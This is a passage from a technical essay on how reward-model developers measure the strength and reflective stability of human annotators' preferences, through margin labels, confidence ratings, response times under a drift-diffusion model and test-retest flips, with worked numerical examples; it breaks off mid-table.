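Two people with equally strong preferences may give different ratings. In the HelpSteer2 data, three to five annotators usually rated each pair, and their raw agreement on direction and strength was a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar ratings for each pair and removing pairs on which people still disagreed widely or whose average rating rounded to zero. The higher figure was measured after most of the disagreement had been removed, so it isn't evidence that people use the scale in the same way.

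The last of these steps removed 22% of the samples. If two annotators tick "slightly better" for A and a third ticks it for B, the average rounds to zero, and the researchers excluded such pairs as "low-confidence preferences". But nobody had asked the annotators how confident they were, and all three may have been certain of a slight preference. Slight preferences in this dataset were also more than noise, since annotators still showed a consistent preference for one reply in 45.5% of the pairs whose two replies had received the same helpfulness score.

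HelpSteer3 shows how much the use of a scale can vary. In three of its four parts (general questions, science and code), ratings clustered around "better" in each direction, while in the multilingual part they clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three parts, may have trained them to give stronger judgements than the multilingual annotators, who came from Translated. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the replies differed less.

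Neither explanation fits all the data on its own. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose ratings clustered around the middle. The code prompts came from the same public collection as the multilingual ones, but their ratings clustered around "better". The cause could be a mixture of both, or something else, such as the models that wrote the replies. A developer who uses the scaled loss on the combined data would give many records double weight without knowing whether the annotators cared more about those comparisons.

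The label also depends on the quality of the rejected reply. As Llama 2 improved from one weekly batch of data to the next, the share of "significantly better" ratings fell and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply. Annotators were increasingly comparing two good replies, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean they had become less demanding. Someone who cares a great deal about candour will tick "slightly better" when both replies are candid, so a margin label is a poor measure of how much she values what decided her choice.

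Comparing each person's ratings only with her own avoids assuming that one person's "clear" preference equals another's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations for each comparison. The method ranks each annotator's "clear" preferences above her "slight" ones and trains the reward model to give the clear ones larger reward gaps. Using these ratings improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

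Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to noise in self-reports and partly to an imbalance between the two labels, which limited the number of usable rankings. The result doesn't show that agreement is a better measure of one person's intensity. Four people may agree because the difference is easy to see, even if none of them cares about it. The tests measure how well a model predicts what people will choose, and agreement helps with that.

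Even a margin label free of all these distortions would measure only Δ. It would be the same for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, as for the traveller whom milk would not harm.

### Clarity and correctness

Confidence ratings are more likely than margin labels to indicate whether a preference would survive reflection. When the annotator says she isn't sure about the dose, she is in effect predicting that more information might change her mind. How good that prediction is depends on what makes her sure or unsure, which social psychologists have studied in people's attitudes to public issues and policies.

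In *Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (2007), John Petrocelli, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker split certainty into clarity, a person's sense that she knows what her attitude is, and correctness, her sense that the attitude is right. A voter may know exactly where she stands on a tax and still wonder whether she is mistaken. In their first experiment, answers about the two behaved statistically as separate measures. In the second, people who expressed an attitude repeatedly became clearer about it. In the third, people who learned that others shared their attitude became surer that it was correct. In the fourth, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to a message arguing against their view.

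Confidence is a less reliable sign of reflective stability because repeating a preference makes people feel surer of it, and therefore harder to persuade otherwise, without giving them any new reason for it. Annotators express similar preferences all day. An annotator who picks the reply with bullet points two hundred times may become very clear that she likes bullet points without ever having considered whether they help her understand anything.

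Agreement from others raises confidence ratings even when it is weak evidence that a preference is stable. If several pharmacists choose the same dose as the annotator, she has good reason to be more confident in it. But if several colleagues share her taste in jokes, she has learned something about them and hardly anything about whether she would keep her own taste. The reply under evaluation can also raise the rating. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies left participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict.

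Feeling correct doesn't necessarily come with the calm that Harsanyi wanted for true preferences, either. The sender of the furious message probably feels entirely correct while typing it, and Niedbala, Hohman and Elleby (2018) found in *When i'm right you're wrong* that feeling correct encourages anger at people who disagree and a readiness to confront them.

*Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) reports three studies in which people who saw an attitude as based on their important values became clearer about it, though no surer that it was correct. Clarity may therefore sometimes indicate that a person's other commitments support the preference. But repetition also raises clarity, and the rating doesn't show which of the two produced it. A developer could instead ask people directly which values their choice depends on.

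### Asking people about their attitudes, or watching them at work

A confidence rating also assumes that people can observe how firmly they hold a view. John Bassili tested this in *Meta-Judgmental Versus Operative Indexes of Psychological Attributes* (1996). Meta-judgmental indexes are people's own reports about an attitude, such as how certain they are of it or how important it is to them. Operative indexes come from the act of answering, such as how extreme or quick the answer is.

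Bassili compared how well the two kinds of index predicted whether people would give up an opinion after a counterargument, and whether they would give the same opinion in a later interview. The operative indexes predicted better overall. A likely reason is that people seldom keep track of how strong their attitudes are, so they have to work out an answer when an interviewer asks, and may rely on whatever comes to mind.

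People who said they were more certain did tend to keep their opinions for longer, so the self-reports had some value. Not every measurable feature of an attitude helped, since ambivalence, which researchers can calculate from how positively and how negatively someone rates the same thing, was not associated with instability in Bassili's data. The more serious limit for idealisation is that the outcome being predicted is whether people keep their opinions. A person may hold on to an opinion against a counterargument because she has a good answer to it or because she is stubborn, and an index that predicts holding on will score well in both cases.

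### When unsure people move to the middle

A confidence question from economics comes closer to what a developer wants to know. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how much money a lottery ticket was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around their answer. They call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. Unlike ordinary margin labels, the question allows for the possibility that someone's answer differs from what she would really want.

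Enke and Graeber found that uncertain people responded less to the odds. They overvalued tickets with a small chance of winning and undervalued tickets with a large chance, as if they had started from a middling value and adjusted it only partway. Making the problem more complex had the same effect. Some of what economists had often explained as a taste for risk may therefore be a response to not knowing the answer.

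Uncertainty could pull margin labels toward the middle of the scale in the same way, although Enke and Graeber did not study preference data. Suppose an annotator's first impression is that recipe A is better by 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the middle and 3 means "much better". If she trusts that impression fully, she will tick "better" or "much better". If she gives it a weight of 0.4 and the middle a weight of 0.6, she ends up at 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is "slightly better". Someone who is certain that recipe A is slightly better would give the same label. A developer could tell the two apart by also asking how confident they are.

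Cognitive uncertainty covers only the doubts a person has. Lonnie can't tell that he is dehydrated, so he would report being quite certain that he wants the milk. High confidence can come from knowledge, but also from repetition, flattery or not knowing that anything is missing. Low confidence that an answer is correct has fewer possible sources, though they include modesty and tiredness, and it often means the person knows she lacks a specific fact. Low ratings are therefore probably more useful than high ones, though nobody seems to have tested this on preference data.

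### What developers can still use

The easiest improvement is to ask the annotator separately how much better the chosen reply is, how clear she is about which reply she prefers, and how sure she is that it is the right choice. "I can't tell" should be a separate option from "they are equally good". These questions take time, so a developer might ask them about only a random tenth of the pairs, which would be enough to estimate how often the answers diverge.

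Low confidence is best used to decide what to do next with a record. An annotator who doubts the dose needs a reliable source, and her choice after reading it is more useful than her first choice counted at half weight. An annotator who says she has no preference doesn't need a source, and the developer can leave her answer out. Neither case justifies discarding the answer of an annotator who is certain of a slight preference, as filters on margin labels now do.

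Developers shouldn't give a record extra weight by treating high confidence as a sign of stability, because too many things other than reflection can produce high confidence. Extra weight for a large margin is easier to defend if the developer aims to give people more of what matters most to them now, but the developer should describe this as a decision to count intensity.

Margin labels have another use, which doesn't require them to track idealisation. To test whether some other marker tracks it, a researcher has to compare people who favour an option equally strongly, and margin labels are an easy way to find them. The match will be rough, because two annotators who both tick "better" can differ a good deal in how much they care. A marker that picked up this remaining difference would look more informative about idealisation than it is. Comparing each annotator's labels with her own other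 labels, and collecting a second measure of intensity, would make that mistake less likely.

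## Response time as a measure of intensity

People usually choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when the two seem about equally good. Response time, the time between seeing a question and answering it, can therefore serve as a measure of intensity alongside margin labels. Measuring it takes no extra effort from annotators, and they don't have to judge how strong their own preferences are. But many other things also affect how fast people answer, including how carefully they think.

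### The drift-diffusion model

A common explanation of the link between speed and strength is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the version that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, an annotator choosing between replies A and B goes through these steps:

1. She takes in the question. The time this needs is called the non-decision time.
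2. She starts weighing the replies with her balance of evidence at zero, favouring neither.
3. The balance moves at an average rate v, the drift, which is proportional to the utility difference. If she prefers A, v is positive. Random noise also pushes the balance up and down.
4. She picks A if the balance reaches a boundary at +a, or B if it reaches −a first.

"Evidence" here means any momentary impression in favour of a reply, so the pleasure of being flattered counts. With the noise set to one unit, the model gives these formulas:

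$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2va)}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. With a = 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give:

| Drift v | Chance of picking A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with Δ = 2va, so the drift-diffusion model predicts the same choice probabilities and also predicts response times.

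Dividing the average choice by the mean response time gives a simple estimate of preference strength, where each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. At v = 0.5, the average choice is about 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92, so the estimate is 0.5. At v = 1.5, the estimate is 0.905/0.603, or 1.5. In general, the average choice is tanh(va), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a, the drift relative to the boundary.

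In this model, a fast answer suggests that the annotator feels strongly about the pair. But for any one pair, she takes just as long on average when noise leads her to pick the reply she likes less, and her fast answers are no more likely than her slow ones to match her preference.

### What times add to choices

Once a preference is fairly strong, choices reveal little about its strength. Someone with a drift of 1.5 has a 38% chance of picking A twenty times in a row. If she does, her choices would look just like those of someone with a drift of 3, but her response times would probably differ, since she takes nearly twice as long on average. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. If a customer skips both a coat and a lamp, her choices don't show which she came closer to buying, but hesitation over the lamp may suggest it was the lamp.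 In their simulations, response times added little for weak preferences, because the choices already varied enough to be informative.

Response times can also help show which option someone prefers. Suppose an annotator whose feelings vary from moment to moment picks the candid reply 60 times in 100, always by a tiny margin, and the flattering one 40 times, by a wide margin. On average she favours the flattering reply, though she picks the candid one more often. The Bradley-Terry formula rules this out by assuming symmetric noise. If she chose the candid reply slowly and the flattering one quickly, that would be a reason to doubt the assumption. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer studied this kind of problem in *Time Will Tell* (2021), and Li and colleagues credit them with showing that response times make preferences easier to identify than choices alone do.

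### Learning from times

Li and colleagues built their method for a system that asks one person a series of questions within a fixed total time and must then identify her favourite option. For each pair of options, the method divides her average choice by her average response time, then uses linear regression to estimate how much she values each feature.

One study tested a method that infers preferences from both choices and response times, using three datasets of food choices from 42, 31 and 39 people. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the method's questions. The method identified the wrong favourite less often than a version that used only choices. This shows that response times help when people behave as the model predicts, but it doesn't test whether they do, because the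 simulated answers came from the same model that the method assumes.

The method also needs an average for each pair, whereas most pairs in chatbot preference data get one answer per person. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by training a second model to predict the average time for a pair from its contents. With a = 1, the simplest approach would look for rewards that minimise

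$$(Y - r\,t)^2$$

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1), r the reward difference and t the predicted time. But if the predicted time is 20% too long, the estimated reward difference will be about 17% too small. So they add a correction based on the actual time T and a rough first estimate of the reward difference, r₀:

$$(Y - (T - t)\,r_0 - r\,t)^2$$

If t is again 20% too long and r₀ is 10% too small, the final estimate is less than 2% too small. The final error is small because it depends only on the product of the two errors, a property known as Neyman orthogonality.

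Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. They also simulated 2,000 comparisons at each of several boundaries:

| | Squared error, a = 0.5 | Squared error, a = 2.5 | Regret, a = 0.5 | Regret, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 13.1 | 20.2 | 0.298 | 0.376 |
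| Times, no correction | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| Times, with correction | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

Regret is the reward lost by following the learned model's picks instead of the best ones. Using response times reduced both measures. The correction mainly improved the estimates of how strong preferences were and made little difference to regret. A further test used real images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset for image generators, but the choices and response times were again simulated.

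ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues also tried with margin labels, assumes much less. It treats a quicker answer as a sign of a stronger preference only within a group of similar records, such as those from one annotator, and it uses only the order of the times. Suppose an annotator answers one pair in 2 seconds and another in 9, and the reward model scores her chosen responses 1 point and 2 points above the rejected ones, respectively. The ordinary penalties for the two records add up to 0.44, and swapping the leads wouldn't change that total. ResponseRank's penalty is 1.53 before the swap and 0.72 after it, so training pushes the quicker choice towards the larger lead.

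In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a reward model trained on choices alone. With choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, it predicted 77.7% of preferences correctly, against 76.3% for choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues made some of the simulated groups answer much more slowly than others. When they ranked all the records together despite these differences, accuracy fell to 69.9%. So comparing response times directly between fast and slow annotators may give worse predictions than ignoring the times.

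The same researchers then tested real response times from people comparing chatbot replies in the MultiPref dataset. Even when they compared times within annotators and accounted for text length, the times weren't a useful sign of preference strength. They suggest that the annotators' other tasks may explain this, since people also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their answers. A simpler interface might produce better data. For now, the evidence that response times improve reward models for chatbots comes from simulations, and the real data don't support it.

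### Reading time and habit

Response times for text include reading time, which can obscure differences in decision time. In the food datasets, people's average non-decision times were 0.37, 0.64 and 0.75 seconds. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word replies. Reading 5% more slowly would add 7.5 seconds, while the gap between the weak and strong preferences in the first two rows of the earlier table was about a third of a second. Decisions about long replies probably take longer than decisions about snacks, but differences in reading time could still account for most of the variation in response times.

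Li and colleagues found that leaving the non-decision time in the data barely affected their results, and Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in it have very little effect on theirs. Neither finding covers reading times that last minutes and differ from pair to pair. Sawarni and colleagues note that the non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. Subtracting an estimate based on word count would help, but people also form preferences as they read. An annotator may stop after an insulting first sentence because she has already made up her mind, or skim both replies because she is bored.

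A habit can look like a strong preference. The simple model starts the balance of evidence at zero, but someone who has picked the reply with bullet points two hundred times may start close to the boundary for picking it. Suppose the boundaries are at +1 and −1 and she starts at +0.8. Even if neither reply appeals to her more, so that the drift is zero, she picks the bullet points 90% of the time and takes 0.36 seconds on average. Dividing her average choice of 0.8 by 0.36 gives 2.2, higher than the 1.5 for the person with a strong preference. A developer could test for habit by showing her pairs in which the reply with bullet points is obviously worse. If she still picks it quickly, or takes unusually long to reject it, habit is a likely explanation.

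### Careful people answer slowly

A careful person waits for more evidence before choosing, which the model represents as a wider boundary. She therefore takes longer even when her preference is strong:

| | Boundary a | Drift v | Picks A | Mean decision time | Average choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, weak preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Hasty, strong preference | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
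| Careful, strong preference | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 1.33 | 0.75 |

The careful person has the same drift as the hasty person with a strong preference, but takes more than twice as long to choose, longer even than the person with a weak preference. Her response times therefore understate the strength of her preference, while her consistent choices overstate it, since her Δ is 6 and the hasty person's is 3.

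Differences of this size are realistic. Li and colleagues estimated boundaries from 0.715 to 2.467 in the dataset with 42 participants. With a drift of 1, the most careful participant would take about five and a half times as long to decide as the least careful.

A developer can separate an annotator's caution from the strength of her preference if she has answered the same questions many times. Her consistency gives 2va, and her average choice divided by her mean time gives v/a. Multiplying the two gives 2v², which does not depend on the boundary a. The result is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the careful person and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for the hasty person with the same preference. The calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. It also requires repeated answers to each pair, unless the developer can estimate an annotator's usual boundary from her other answers.

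ResponseRank compares an annotator only with herself, which removes the effect of her being generally careful but not the effect of her being more careful about some questions than others. She might immediately pick the funnier of two jokes but hesitate over two doses of a child's medicine because a mistake could do harm. Ranking her answers by speed would then treat her preference about the jokes as the stronger one.

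### Speed and reflection

Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, had a Δ of 3 in favour of milk, which with a boundary of 1 means a drift of 1.5. He would take 0.60 seconds on average to choose, and so would the traveller whom milk wouldn't harm, so Lonnie's response times couldn't have predicted that learning the facts would reverse his preference. After the reversal, his Δ would be −2 and his drift −1, and he would take 0.76 seconds on average.

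In the drift-diffusion model, the drift stays the same throughout a decision. A wider boundary gives the noise more time to average out, so the answer reflects the person's present preference more reliably, but it doesn't supply a missing fact or a new argument. Real people sometimes notice something halfway through and change their minds, but a slow answer may equally mean that someone was torn, distracted or still reading. Response times may well predict whether people repeat an answer, as studies of kidney allocation suggest, but intensity could also explain that.

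Among equally strong preferences, those expressed more slowly may even be more stable. Suppose two annotators both strongly prefer dose A. One picks it immediately because the reply sounds confident, while the other first checks the dose against the child's weight. The second annotator's preference is probably more stable because she has already done some of the reflecting that might have changed her mind. A developer who gave fast answers more weight would favor the first annotator's choice. No study described here has tested how common such cases are, but they are a good reason not to weight records by speed.

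Response times are more useful for matching people by intensity when testing another marker. For this, the annotation tool should record when both replies appear and when the annotator chooses between them, before she rates the strength of her preference or explains it. The developer should then compare her times only across texts of similar length and questions with similar stakes. If her times and margin labels disagree, the developer has reason to doubt the match, but not to assume that the times are right.

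## Why intensity alone can pass all four tests

An annotator who badly wants the flattering reply may choose it again on a retest and after a prompt to reflect. She may also dismiss a fact that counts against it, and use a chatbot that flatters her at home. She would then have passed all four tests proposed as markers of reflective stability without reflecting well. Both the psychology of attitudes and the arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry model suggest that this could happen often.

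### What psychologists mean by a strong attitude

An attitude, in psychology, is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as approving of a tax or disliking a brand. In 1995, the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined the strength of an attitude by its consequences. Miller and Peterson (2004), in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, quote their definition as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". They then list what this involves, and most of the list matches the markers:

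| A strong attitude | Marker of reflective stability |
|---|---|
| Lasts over time | The person gives the same answer when asked again |
| Resists change | She keeps her answer after a reflection prompt, and doesn't reverse it under new information |
| Guides behaviour | She picks in practice what she claims to want |
| Affects how she handles information | No matching marker |

Ghafouri and colleagues use similar signs to recognise a genuine preference. It should be stable over time, survive equivalent wordings, predict actual choices and fit with related attitudes. An answer that passes these checks has much of what defines a strong attitude, but the checks don't settle whether the annotator would keep it after good reflection.

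The overlap doesn't yet show that intensity is enough to pass. Intensity is only how strongly someone favours an option now, while Krosnick and Petty's "strength" also includes how long the attitude lasts. The wish to send a furious message is intense, but it is gone by morning, so it isn't a strong attitude in their sense and would fail a retest the next day. Repeating the question is therefore a reasonable way to filter out passing moods, but an entrenched craving would still pass.

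Attitude strength may not be a single thing either. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) call it an umbrella term for several kinds of outcome with different causes and psychological processes. Miller and Peterson report that people write letters and give money over political issues that matter to them personally, but not over issues that they merely consider important for the country. An attitude can therefore be strong in one respect and weak in another, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the rest.

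Strong attitudes don't always resist change. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since Krosnick and Petty's definition, describes persuasion techniques that work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Xu and Petty (2022) gave people messages that opposed their views on gun control. Those whose views were based more on their morals were more resistant to a one-sided message, but more open to a message that also included good arguments for their own side. So the wording of a reflection prompt could determine whether strong preferences survive it more often than weak ones.

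Some of the tests also overlap. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* explains that an attitude is unlikely to predict later behaviour unless it lasts until then, which is an important reason why strong attitudes predict behaviour better. An annotator who repeats her answer and then acts on it has passed two tests, but both partly measure whether her preference lasted, so they are not fully independent evidence.

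### The same result in numbers

The Bradley-Terry model shows how far intensity alone can take someone. Suppose an annotator picks reply A with probability p and decides afresh each time. She gives the same answer twice if she picks A both times or B both times:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If her utility difference Δ is 1, then p is 0.731 and she repeats her answer 61% of the time (0.534 + 0.072). At Δ = 3, she repeats it 91% of the time.

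In this invented example, the other tests all push against A. A reflection prompt lowers everyone's Δ by 1.5, and learning a relevant fact lowers it by 2. Acting on the choice lowers it by 1, because choosing A in real life takes some effort.

| | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 61% | 79% | 91% |
| Picks A after the reflection prompt | 38% | 62% | 82% |
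| Picks A after learning the fact | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Picks in practice what she said she preferred | 50% | 68% | 84% |

The columns differ only in intensity. Reflection shifted all three people's preferences by the same amount, but someone who saw only their answers might think it had hardly affected the person with the strongest preference. If each test starts from the person's original preference, the person at Δ = 3 has a 48% chance of picking A in her first answer and in all four tests, while the person at Δ = 1 has less than a 3% chance.

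The person at Δ = 3 really does pass the reflection test in this example. Reflection lowers each person's Δ by 1.5, so she ends up at 1.5 and still prefers A, while the person at Δ = 1 ends up at −0.5 and now prefers B. But a developer who already knew how strongly each of them felt would have expected both results.

Real answers follow this pattern at least roughly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over several sessions. They estimated each participant's Δ for the repeated comparisons from that participant's other answers. Participants gave their usual answer about four percentage points more often for each extra point of Δ. But those who weighed more of the patients' features, or took longer to decide, were less consistent even after controlling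 for Δ. Errors in the estimates of Δ could explain part of that.

The table also assumes that a fact affects everyone equally, which may underestimate how well strong preferences hold up. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) distinguishes commitment to a position from embeddedness, or how closely an attitude is linked to a person's values, knowledge and sense of self. More committed people judged information more selectively, and their attitudes tended to become more extreme. People with more embedded attitudes sought more information.

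Suppose two annotators both start at Δ = 3, and one is so committed that she gives the unwelcome fact only half its proper weight. Her Δ falls to 2, and she keeps her choice 88% of the time. The other gives the fact its full weight, so her Δ falls to 1 and she keeps her choice 73% of the time. The committed annotator would look more stable because she underweighted the fact.

A high Δ can also mean that an annotator's answers contain little noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a version of the model in which Δ is the difference in reward divided by the amount of noise, which can vary from prompt to prompt. If tiredness doubled an annotator's noise without changing how much she cared about the replies, her Δ would drop from 3 to 1.5, and she would repeat her answers 70% of the time instead of 91%.

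### Cravings that pass and tastes that fail

A test of persistence can give a false positive, when someone keeps an answer that good reflection would change, or a false negative, when they change an answer that good reflection would leave alone.

Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, could easily be a false positive. Learning that he is dehydrated would reverse his preference, but a researcher who only asks him to think again doesn't tell him this. If thinking again lowers his Δ from 3 to 1.5, he still picks milk 82% of the time.

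The tea drinker is a likely false negative. Suppose her Δ is 0.5 in favour of tea and reflection would never change it. She picks tea 62% of the time, so she gives the same answer twice only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

A filter based on repeated answers can therefore make a dataset worse. A dataset might have 100 records of cravings like Lonnie's and 100 of mild tastes like the tea drinker's. If the developer asks everyone again and keeps only the repeated answers, about 91 cravings and 53 tastes remain, and the cravings' share rises from 50% to 63%. If the developer asks a third time and filters again, it rises to about 75%.

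This result depends on the mix of preferences in the dataset. If the strong preferences were loyalties and the weak ones were answers made up on the spot, the same filter would improve the dataset. The developer can't tell from the repeated answers which of the two datasets they have.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used retest results in this way. People compared chatbot replies written with and without access to their personal memories. Three days later, ten participants answered some of the questions again, and repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices but only 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones. The researchers therefore used only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one reply. This probably removed a lot of noise, but it may also have removed many mild, settled tastes.

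A developer can lose fewer of these tastes by counting how often people choose each option instead of how often their answers match. If a researcher counted matches, they would need roughly 2,200 pairs of answers for an 80% chance of telling the tea drinker from someone who answers at random, at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted how often she chose tea, they would need about 130 single answers. Nobody would answer the same question 130 times, so in practice the researcher would have to combine her answers to many similar questions.

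Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent answers can contain a real preference. They regard an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference that developers can measure and may defensibly train on. In the simple model, she would contradict herself on 37.5% of retests. A developer who dropped every contradicted answer would lose more than a third of her records, though her preference hadn't changed.

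### What noise alone cannot produce

Persistence depends heavily on intensity, but the direction of people's changes doesn't have to. If an annotator's preference stays the same and her answers vary only because of noise, she picks A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with the same probability. Each kind of flip happens about 20% of the time at Δ = 1 and about 4.5% of the time at Δ = 3. People with stronger preferences flip less often, but their flips are just as balanced, so adding up flips across many people gives roughly equal totals in the two directions.

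Suppose 1,000 annotators compare a flattering reply with a candid one, and compare the same two replies again a month later. Between the two sessions, 130 switch from the flattering reply to the candid one, and 70 switch the other way. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could easily be chance. It uses only the people who switched:

$$\frac{(130 - 70)^2}{130 + 70} = \frac{3600}{200} = 18$$

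If noise were the only cause, the result would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 18 about one time in 45,000. So noise around unchanged preferences explains these flips very poorly.

The flips can also show how large the change was. If everyone's Δ shifts by the same amount δ, the model gives:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ then } B)}{P(B \text{ then } A)} = e^{-\delta}$$

Δ cancels out of this formula. With A as the flattering reply, the ratio is 130/70, or 1.86, which gives a δ of about −0.6. The 95% range is about −0.9 to −0.3.

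This solves the problem with the earlier reflection test, where a shift of −1.5 seemed to affect people very differently:

| | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A after reflection | 38% | 82% |
| Picks A, then B | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| Picks B, then A | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Ratio of the two kinds of flip | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The ratio correctly shows that reflection moved strong and weak preferences equally, whereas persistence alone would suggest that it had little effect on the strong ones. Strong preferences flip less often, so measuring the ratio among them takes more people. If the shift varies from person to person, the ratio is a kind of average weighted toward the people who flip most.

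Asking a third time can show whether the change lasts. An annotator with a steady Δ of 1 who picks A and then B will still pick A 73% of the time when asked again, because her second answer was only noise. If 600 of the 1,000 annotators chose the flattering reply the first time and 540 chose it the second time, a third count close to 540 would suggest a lasting change, while one close to 600 would suggest that something temporary, such as a mood, had affected the second answers.

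Flips can balance even when people have changed their minds. Suppose 100 people switch to the candid reply and 100 switch to the flattering one, so McNemar's statistic is 0. They could all be answering noisily, or they could all have changed their minds, in opposite directions. Another round helps here too, because if the flips were noise, the two groups should choose the candid reply about equally often. If everyone had really changed their minds, nearly all of the people who switched to the candid reply would choose it again, and hardly any of the others would.

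### When flips mislead

The test can fail if a researcher returns only to people who chose the flattering reply, because every flip will then be towards the candid one, even if no preference has changed. The researcher needs to ask both groups again, or a random sample of everyone. They should also vary which reply appears on the left, as Keswani and colleagues did with their patients, since a habit of clicking on one side could otherwise look like a change of preference. If a few annotators supply most of the 200 flips, the statistic will exaggerate the evidence, because it treats the flips as independent. Remembering an earlier answer is less of a problem. It makes people repeat themselves more often, but the flips stay balanced if the effect is equal for both replies.

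A change in noise is a bigger problem. Suppose nobody's preference changes, but everyone is tired in the second session and their answers are twice as noisy. An annotator whose Δ was 3 now answers as if it were 1.5, and she switches away from her favourite reply 4.5 times as often as she switches to it. If most people began by favouring the flattering reply, the flips would look like a shift towards candour.

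Choices can also become less noisy with repetition. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found that people who made the same risky choices again became more consistent, but no more likely to choose the options with the highest average payoff.

The researcher can check for tiredness by using other annotators' answers to sort the pairs into two groups, those where most people favour flattery and those where most favour candour. Tiredness moves answers in both groups towards an even split, so flips would mostly be towards candour in the first group and towards flattery in the second. A real shift towards candour would produce more flips towards candour in both groups.

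Ghafouri and colleagues call the inconsistency in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, directionally biased, but they are comparing different people. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a hundred-point scale, than the more consistent half. This doesn't show that any one person's ratings moved in a particular direction. The scale's upper limit might explain some of the gap, since an annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 can't contradict herself by much.

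The kidney study has better evidence of change within individuals. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and found that agreement between models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). If people's preferences and noise had stayed constant, the time between sessions shouldn't have mattered. The participants with the most stable answers also came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this could be due to mental fatigue or to people working out what they cared about, but the choices alone don't show which.

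The same difficulty would remain even if the 130 and 70 flips passed every check and the change lasted for months. The annotators might have thought about the kind of advice they wanted, but they might instead have read an article mocking people who like flattering chatbots, or taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A control prompt could help rule out the hint. Persuasion is harder to rule out because it can produce the same one-sided, lasting shift as good reflection. If Carlsmith's novel turned many altruists into egoists, their choices would also flip mostly in one direction and stay there.

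## Asking again: test-retest stability

Test-retest stability is probably the easiest of the four markers to measure, because a developer only has to ask an annotator to compare the same pair of replies again. If she contradicts herself, her two answers can't both be what she would settle on after good reflection. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what else a contradiction shows.

### No opinion, or a bad question?

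In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the answers correlated only weakly on several issues, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion to report. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the term "non-attitudes" originally referred to these answers.

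Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that poor survey questions explain much of the instability. On this view, people can hold steady opinions that a vague question records badly.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In an invented example, 70% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question in any two rounds of a survey:

| | 40% have a fixed opinion and 60% answer at random | Everyone has a fixed opinion, but each answer misreports it 18% of the time |
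|---|---|---|
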